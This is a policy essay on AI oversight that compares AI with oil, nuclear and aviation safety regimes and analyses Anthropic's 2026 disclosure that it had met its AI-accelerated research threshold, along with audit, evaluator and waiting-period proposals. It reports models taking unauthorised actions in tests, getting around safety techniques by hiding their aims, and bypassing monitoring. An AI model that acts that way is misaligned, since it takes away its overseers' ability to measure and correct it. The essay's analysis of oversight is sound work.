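The government suspended deepwater drilling for about five months. By October it had made the voluntary standard compulsory and given companies a year to comply. In 2013, it added independent audits and gave every worker the authority to stop work that looked immediately dangerous. It also broke up the old regulator, which had both collected oil revenue and policed safety.

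The American rule is still weaker than the British one in that the regulator doesn't have to accept an operator's safety programme before work begins. The operator writes the programme, has it audited every three years and sends in the results. The regulator does approve individual wells, and can shut down a platform that breaks the rules.

The presidential commission on the spill found that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers were over four times as likely to die per hour worked in US waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both. This is some evidence that the rules matter, but Europe and the US differ in other ways too, and worker deaths are a poor measure of blowout risk, as the Deepwater Horizon had just shown. It's also hard to tell whether the 2010 rule helped, because oil prices collapsed in 2014 and companies then drilled much less.

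The commission wanted the oil industry to create its own version of INPO, and warned that the American Petroleum Institute couldn't run it credibly while lobbying for the industry. INPO doesn't lobby, so as to stay credible. But in 2011 the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety within the American Petroleum Institute.

### What AI could borrow

NASA's reporting system is probably the easiest thing to copy. An engineer who accidentally switches off a filter, or sees a model bypass its monitoring, could tell a neutral body that removes the names and warns other developers. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed had no such channel with agreed rules on what they could share. But there are so few leading developers that removing names may not hide which company a report came from.

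Peer inspection would be harder for AI companies. Nuclear companies in the 1980s mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so an engineer from one could inspect another's plant without learning much that would help win customers. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic could learn trade secrets worth billions of dollars. METR can do some of this inspection work because it doesn't sell models, but no insurer or licensing body backs it.

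Developers can already write something like a safety case, and the eight numbered claims in Anthropic's August report come fairly close. But they can't yet calculate risk as offshore engineers do for a fire wall. Those engineers can estimate how often a platform will burn from records of past leaks and fires, while nobody has a comparable record of models that tried to escape or helped to make a weapon. Assessors then tend to rely on the fact that nothing has gone wrong so far, as METR partly did with Opus 4.6. That is better than no evidence, but the Nimrod's assessors reasoned the same way.

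The FAA had to certify Boeing's 737 MAX and could ground it, but California's officials have neither power over AI models. The European Commission has more power than California, but like the FAA, it would have to judge a model mainly from the developer's own account. It would also have to notice when a company changes a model or its safeguards after the assessment, as Boeing did with MCAS.

The biggest gap in AI may be the lack of shared liability. No law makes Google pay if an OpenAI model causes a catastrophe, and no insurer can close a developer by refusing to cover it. A nuclear company stands to lose money from trouble at another company's plant, whereas an AI company may expect to gain customers from trouble at a rival. AI companies still have some reason to worry about one another, because a disaster at one could lead to strict laws for all of them.

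## What happened when an AI company reported reaching its own capability threshold?

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. No US regulator could order it to stop, and its policy no longer contained a promise to stop. The following weeks were therefore a rare test of disclosure without a duty to act. Critics used the disclosure effectively, but Anthropic's shares began trading nine days later as planned. The company delayed training its next model, though the threshold may not have been the reason.

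### Doubling the pace of progress

Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress could accelerate dramatically. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic sets three conditions for dramatic acceleration:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much.
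- AI research tools plausibly account for a large part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, progress will probably accelerate even more.

The policy includes an example of what doubling means. In an ordinary year, a company might train with 3 times as much computing power and make its methods 3 times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a 9-fold increase in computing power. A company that doubles its pace makes two years of progress in one, so it gains about 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. If its computing power still only triples, its methods have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years.

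On this scale, small errors in measuring the pace make a big difference, so nobody can identify the day a company crosses a line like this. At METR's main estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, a 9-fold yearly gain would become 65-fold. At the ends of METR's range, 1.5 and 2.8, it would become 27-fold or about 470-fold.

Anthropic also revised the definition in April and July 2026. In July it decided that the threshold isn't met if AI helps a great deal but overall progress doesn't speed up, because such a trend might continue without accelerating. For example, if good ideas were running out and people working alone would make only half as much progress as before, AI could double their progress and only restore the old pace. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an ever faster rate. It admits that this has "proven difficult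 to operationalize".

### From "may" to "have met"

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, is dated 26 October. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that about 90 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic conceded that its safeguards were incomplete and that people had already got around some of them. According to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), the company's models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their aims, and Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

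Anthropic amended the filing twice in the next 15 days. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the three versions.

| Date | Document | On the acceleration of research |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original filing | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
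| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold because of the progress it expected |

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the day before it announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner points out that the system card and the filing can both be right, since the card covers one model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research. But anyone deciding whether to object to the release would have wanted to know first what Anthropic disclosed a day later.

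It makes sense to let a company count a threshold as reached when it expects to reach it. Test scores show how fast research was going when the company built the models, so a company that waits for them may find out months late. Acting on a forecast is more cautious but harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic didn't tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but couldn't publish them because Anthropic had redacted them.

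By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages that it had met the threshold. The policy requires Anthropic to discuss its thresholds in risk reports, but not to announce immediately that it has met one. Securities law gave it a more urgent reason to disclose this, because investors can sue over misleading omissions in a share-offering document. The public therefore probably found out in November because Anthropic was selling shares. Otherwise, it might have had to wait for the next risk report, due by mid-February.

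### What would the old policy have required?

Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar threshold. In March 2025, Anthropic separated dramatic acceleration from a lower threshold, automating an entry-level researcher's work, and attached safeguards to each. For dramatic acceleration, the policy required at least enough security to stop state-backed hackers from stealing the model. Anthropic also expected to have to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

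| | 2025 policy, for dramatic acceleration | Version 3.4, at the current threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Security | At least enough to stop state-backed thieves | Ambitious research projects on security, with no level that Anthropic must reach |
| Misaligned models | An argument that the company has dealt with the risk | Systematic tests of how models behave |
| Monitoring | Whatever the argument needs | Logs of all critical AI development, which AI searches for threats from staff and models |
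| If safeguards aren't ready | Equally strong interim measures, or a halt | No halt, unless one of two conditions about competitors applies |
| Outside scrutiny | Expert advice on the company's assessments | A published review of some redacted risk reports |

The old threshold was probably harder to reach. Like the current one, it required two years of progress in one, but Anthropic measured this against the pace from 2018 to 2024, when it estimated that effective computing power grew about 35-fold a year. Two years at that pace would be a gain of more than 1,000-fold, compared with 81-fold in the current example. Anthropic could therefore have met the current threshold in November without meeting the old one. The lower threshold, for entry-level research, would have been harder to avoid. Anthropic could barely rule it out in February, just before dropping that threshold.

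Even if Anthropic had met the old threshold, it might not have paused. It could have used its escape clause by arguing that a careless rival was just as close, or its board could have changed the policy. But it would have had to explain either choice publicly, and people would have recognised it as a retreat. Under the current policy, Anthropic can carry on without an exception or an amendment.

The policy does commit Anthropic to extra work at this threshold. One step extends a goal Anthropic met in October, which was to beat outsiders at finding ways around its filters. Anthropic's test pitted an automated system against reward programmes that ran between April and September, but the test covered only the filters for biological weapons. The policy calls for the same standard across the safeguards on Anthropic's public models.

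#### Does the review have to happen?

Anthropic's policy requires an external review only if a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. In November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of expected progress, not because of any current model, and it had just written that Mythos 5.2 did not meet it. The policy, read literally, might let Anthropic publish a heavily redacted report on its current models without a review.

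That would be a strange result, since the company could announce the threshold early and still avoid the main duty that comes with it. It would also be hard to defend, because Cotra concluded on 6 November, from METR's measurements of past progress, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic will probably arrange a review anyway, since it voluntarily let METR examine the August report, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand a review of any report.

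Expected models do count under one of the policy's rules on competitors. Anthropic must delay development as needed if it will "imminently" have a model above the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would struggle to claim such a lead. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the October filing, says the company spent the summer struggling to keep up with OpenAI.

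### Critics, Congress and investors

Most of the informed criticism in early November responded to METR. Cotra called its report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. On 9 November, Mowshowitz backed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give legislators the evidence that METR had to leave out. Both wrote before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. No subpoena had become public by early December.

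On 18 November, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a statement in which well-known figures condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news report, adds that the statement called for limits on Anthropic's political influence. The signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker and co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face. The Next Web reported that the statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and that another group, the Center for AI Safety, had organised it. By 24 November, the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

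Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, went further than the statement and accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while privately telling investors that self-improving AI was their competitive advantage. But the plan was already public. Mowshowitz had found it in the October filing, which he took to mean that using AI to build better AI was the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company expected to lose to its rivals without it. The share offering gave critics better material on this point than the risk reports had, because investors need to know how a company intends to make money.

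At least part of the complaint predated the November filings, since the organisers cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The statement also appeared on the eve of the share sale, when it would attract the most attention. It may have damaged Anthropic's reputation, but it didn't stop the sale.

Investors' reaction to the threshold is almost impossible to measure. Economists could check how share prices moved on the day the first toxic chemical figures came out, but Anthropic's shares had no public market price until 19 November. Investors also had other news to consider. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the amendment of 2 November also revealed the quarterly loss and about $895 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure.

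Shareholders would have little formal power over Anthropic even if they were worried. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the board. Shareholders can still sell their shares, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money. Their clearest reaction came on 30 November, when the share price rose after Anthropic announced its delay. This suggests that a short delay didn't worry them, though a long one might.

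Anthropic's employees knew more than any of these groups, since at least 200 of them could read the full August report. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. The October filing mentions concerns about catastrophic risk "within our organization", but outsiders can't tell whether employees pressed for a delay in November.

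### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic's strongest defence is that it disclosed early that it had reached the threshold. It could have waited until its test scores clearly showed a doubling, and few outsiders could have proved that the disclosure was late. In its view, none of its released models had met the threshold. METR had agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

On 30 November, Amodei made the wider argument that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are very large, and companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He thinks the danger depends heavily on how companies build AI and how governments oversee it, so a careful company does more good by taking part than by leaving the field to others.

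He also expects Anthropic's example to spread through hiring. When researchers join because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says this works better when Anthropic is ahead, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to act on its mission.

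Amodei argued for responding to the acceleration by slowing down without stopping. He presented the access for outside evaluators, the training delay and the pause in general releases as early steps towards the laws he was proposing.

This position is coherent, and the delay makes it more credible. But it depends on Anthropic noticing if its models can't be made safe, and a month earlier the company had told investors that its ability to measure alignment might decline. A promise to stop after losing confidence is much weaker if the evidence that should lower that confidence is getting harder to collect. Outsiders also don't know what evidence would change Amodei's mind.

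### Did disclosure cause the delay?

Anthropic's behaviour changed. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that the company would admit evaluators but slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, it had delayed a model on its own. Disclosure is a plausible reason, because the METR report, the threshold announcement and the public statement all came during those five weeks.

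Other reasons for the delay are also plausible. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security. That need could have come from the expected acceleration or from the summer's incidents. Completing the share sale may also have made a delay easier to afford, and Amodei had been calling for slower development since September.

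Anthropic had also interrupted its work before, without reporting that it had met any threshold. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams after its models took unauthorised actions during tests. Researchers who normally train new models were assigned to safeguards, and product teams stopped building new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. In that respect, the summer pause was firmer than the policy's response to the threshold, which sets no criteria that Anthropic must meet before continuing.

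The effects on public debate are easier to trace. METR's report led Cotra and Mowshowitz to write about the acceleration, and journalists and critics could quote facts from the share-offering documents. METR may have influenced those documents too. Its team finished work on 29 October, and four days later Anthropic added the warning about the threshold and the admission that it had previously missed an acceleration. But Anthropic had its own data and might have made the same changes without METR.

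One case also can't show how disclosure would work at a company that cares less about its reputation for safety. Anthropic chose to define the threshold, give METR access and tell investors its conclusion. A rival with the same rate of progress but no such threshold would have had nothing comparable to announce, and its critics would have had much less information to use.

By 2 December, Anthropic had not revised its policy in response to meeting the threshold. Its next model could begin training in January. The next risk report isn't due until mid-February, and an external reviewer would have 30 days to comment after receiving it. Anthropic could therefore start training the model before the public sees either the forecasts behind the November announcement or an independent review of them.

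## Which proposals would tie disclosure to a duty to act?

When Anthropic announced in November that it had met its research threshold, no outsider gained the power to make it act. Several proposals would give outsiders that power, to widely varying degrees.

| Proposal | What would trigger action | Who decides | What it could force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises that depend on rivals | Evidence that rivals are careful or far behind | The company | Nothing from outside |
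| Joint declarations | Nothing specific | Each signatory | Nothing |
| Resident evaluators | What the evaluators see | Evaluators report, the company responds | Bad publicity |
| Compulsory audits | The calendar | An auditor, then whoever the law names | Access to evidence, perhaps repairs |
| Power to block | An unacceptable risk | A government agency | A halt to training, internal use or release |
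| Compulsory wait | A much more capable new model | The law, with an agency able to extend it | Months without using the model to build the next one |

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic has already adopted the least demanding of these proposals. Appendix A of its Responsible Scaling Policy requires it to delay models above the automated-research threshold in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but this duty ends once it no longer believes it is well ahead. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it must delay as needed to match or exceed their safeguards.

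A third promise applies when one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make "a significant effort" to match it, though it won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these situations apply. A rival's risk report helps only if a careless company couldn't have published the same report. Suppose half of Anthropic's rivals are careful, but all of them publish reassuring reports. Reading a rival's report would leave Anthropic 50% confident that the rival is careful. If an outside reviewer approves 90% of careful companies and 10% of careless ones, approval would raise that confidence to 90%.

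Even that may not be enough, because the promise requires strong evidence about every close competitor. With four approved rivals, the chance that all four are careful is 66% (0.9 to the fourth power). A stricter reviewer who approved only 2% of careless companies would raise it to about 92%. Anthropic also can't meet the other condition, clear evidence of a lead, if its rivals hide their best models.

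If every company made only conditional promises, they could all wait for one another forever. Anthropic tries to avoid this by publishing evidence of its own safety first, hoping others will follow. But Anthropic also judges the evidence about its rivals, and when that evidence is unclear, it may continue development. The promises are easy to make and seem unlikely to stop any development soon.

### Declarations that companies sign together

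If rival AI companies promised to slow down together, none would have to go first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Three joint statements followed, but none requires a pause.

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives by the next day. The signatories ask the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary, but they leave open whether to use those tools and on what evidence. OpenAI endorsed the effort, saying that the world might need to slow AI down "at some point in the future".

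A sceptic could say this lets companies support caution without slowing down. Mowshowitz replies in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that companies and governments will be unable to coordinate when they need to unless they lay the groundwork in advance.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, goes into more detail. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of protection:

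- controls on models during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The fourth layer links a finding to a repair, but nobody outside the company can make the directors act. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

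Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web, they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so each signatory can decide what to do about a bad result. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

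### Evaluators who work inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay calling for slower development, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. They would check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. The first team came from METR. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

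The consulting firm Accenture will provide evaluators too. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that resident evaluators can watch a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk directly to staff. This could be a big improvement on reading a finished report. METR's review of the August report's section on automated research came out nearly three months after the report, whereas a resident evaluator might learn of a bad decision before the company carries it out. But if the company ignores the evaluator's warning, the evaluator can only publish it.

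*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Accenture has a different problem, because Anthropic pays it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

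Amodei compares resident evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside large banks. The comparison supports the idea, but bank supervisors have protections and powers that resident evaluators lack. They work for the government, a bank can't send them home, and their agencies can order it to change. Even so, Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not forced the bank to fix its problems quickly enough. Resident evaluators therefore need both a legal right to stay and an agency willing to act on what they find.

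### Trust, verify and audit

SB 53 was meant to carry out the recommendations of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which an expert group published in June 2025. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would disclose what they know about their models, and outside evaluators, whistleblowers and incident reports would help others check those disclosures. It cited tobacco companies, which had known far more about the harm from smoking than they told the public. It also called for legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith, similar to what some security researchers have when they look for software flaws.

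The report took no position on particular bills and did not specify which finding should stop a model. Its approach would mainly require companies to allow outside checks, which SB 53 left mostly voluntary.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a stronger form of verification in which auditors get deep, secure access to private information, check the company's safety claims, and compare its practices with whatever standards exist. It defines four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit of particular systems over a limited time to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. If the level were published, readers could judge how much the auditor could have missed, which they couldn't do from a simple "pass".

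A 269-page draft bill in the House of Representatives, released on 4 June, would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In exchange, it would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) adds that one safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The trade would be a poor one if the audits had no consequences, because states couldn't impose any themselves.

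Cotra's objection that AI has no settled standards for auditors to apply counts against these plans too. But financial auditing once had a similar problem. In the 1930s, Congress required US public companies to have their accounts audited, though auditors at the time often didn't count a company's inventory themselves. In 1938, the drug company McKesson & Robbins turned out to have invented about $19 million of assets, including goods in warehouses that did not exist. Auditors then made it standard practice to observe inventory counts and confirm with customers what they owed. Better standards followed the requirement, but only after a fraud, and a comparable failure with AI could do far more harm.

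A law would also have to specify what happens after a failed audit. If the company only had to publish the result, the audit would be just another disclosure. The law could instead bar the company from releasing its next model until it fixed the problem, but then the auditor's judgement would be worth billions of dollars, and the company would want to influence the choice of auditor.

### A government power to block

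*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. The bill would also override state AI laws.

Amodei's November plan includes a similar power but would generally let states go further. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes his view that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". The plan covers only companies at or near the frontier and has five parts:

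- A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Evaluators with roughly the access of an employee would work inside every frontier company.
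- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build future ones.
- A company could not train or release models above certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match.

The first part would cover internal models much earlier than SB 53's public reports do. The fifth resembles the promise Anthropic dropped in February, except that the law would apply it to every leading company in the country. That would answer much of the complaint about pausing alone. Karnofsky's other complaints would remain, because some of the safeguards might still be unachievable and companies would still be tempted to deny that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's own policy now says that third parties should probably decide whether a developer's safety argument is good enough.

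In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) doubts that the government can avoid contested decisions. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but a procedure can't supply missing evidence. Lifland still supports giving the government this power because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

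A bill would have to assign the burden of proof, and much depends on that choice. If the government must show that a model is dangerous, it will often lose because the evidence is often unclear. If the company must show that the model is safe, the same uncertainty could stop nearly every advanced model. Amodei's blocking power seems to put the burden on the government, while his thresholds put more of it on the company.

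### A wait before the next model

The fourth part of the plan avoids some of this difficulty because nobody has to decide that a model is dangerous. Once a company has trained a model with "significantly greater capabilities", it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could make the wait much longer. A company would gain nothing here by understating the danger, though it might understate how much more capable the new model was, or make many small improvements that each fell below the threshold.

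The wait could also make disclosure more useful. Under Anthropic's policy, an external reviewer has 30 days to comment on a risk report. If the company wrote the report as soon as training ended, a 60-day wait would let the review appear before the model started helping to build its successor. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is too short for that. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a newsletter post on the plan, that Anthropic may still use the model for safety and security work during those 14 days. Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments and has not made them permanent commitments.

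Several critics think even the longer wait would achieve too little, because a company can continue its research with the previous model while it waits. Suppose research runs at 2 times its unaided speed with the new model and 1.8 times with the old one. In 60 days, the company would do 108 days' worth of unaided work with the old model instead of 120 with the new one. Once it could use the new model, it would make up the difference in six days.

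The loss grows when each model is much better than the last, and it adds up over several models. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate the total. It estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

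Lifland's figures are similar, as expected, since they come from the same group's modelling. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. By the same method, Anthropic's six-week training delay pushes back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. These forecasts rest on a long chain of guesses about how AI will speed up research, but it is hard to dispute that research continues during the wait.

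In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and argues that the driver needs to stop. Lifland also wants more than Amodei does. He would limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research, and ideally pause that research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates a slowdown with China. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Lifland and Amodei both also want talks with Beijing, because neither can get what he wants from domestic law alone if China keeps developing AI.

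### The case against a duty to act

Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing "regulatory capture", in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control, for instance by enforcing rules that keep new competitors out.

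The worry is reasonable. Suppose complying with the law costs $100 million a year. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, by Mowshowitz's account, so the law would cost it about 0.15% of its annual revenue at that rate. A company with annual revenue of $500 million would spend 20%. Anthropic has also started doing several things it wants the law to require, which would give it a head start on its rivals.

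Exempting companies far from the frontier would protect most small developers, but not a newcomer trying to catch up. A rule isn't bad just because Anthropic has an interest in it, since airlines with good maintenance also benefit when regulators ground careless ones. The sensible response is to watch who writes the standards and to keep the companies from choosing or paying the people who apply them. The power to block models would also bind Anthropic, which has more to lose from a halted model than most of its critics do.

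Opponents also fear that a law would lock in the wrong standards, and Anthropic's record supports this concern. Its 2023 policy treated early signs of self-replication as grounds for much stronger safeguards. A year later, the company decided that the abilities it had described didn't justify those safeguards, and made the threshold a trigger for further tests instead. It also dropped the sixfold safety margin in its testing, because the science was too immature to establish the right margin. If a law had copied the 2023 policy, companies might have spent years meeting requirements that Anthropic itself had abandoned. Anthropic now considers fixed lists of future safeguards "overly rigid".

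This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against a law that specifies who decides and what they can order, and lets an agency set and update the tests. British offshore regulators work roughly this way when they accept or reject a platform's safety case. The drawback is that companies are less certain what the agency will demand.

The most persuasive objection may be that disclosure should come first because regulators don't yet know enough. An agency that can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one will either approve everything or block models at random. In 2025, Amodei similarly called for a federal transparency standard while the science of testing was still developing. Legislators would use reports, incident data and audits to learn which safeguards work, and could then write better rules.

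Regulators may not learn enough from the current disclosures, which have undefined ratings and heavy redactions. They also learn by making decisions, such as when a company has to answer their questions before it can proceed. And "disclosure first" needs a date or event that starts the second step. For American offshore oil, that event was the Deepwater Horizon explosion.
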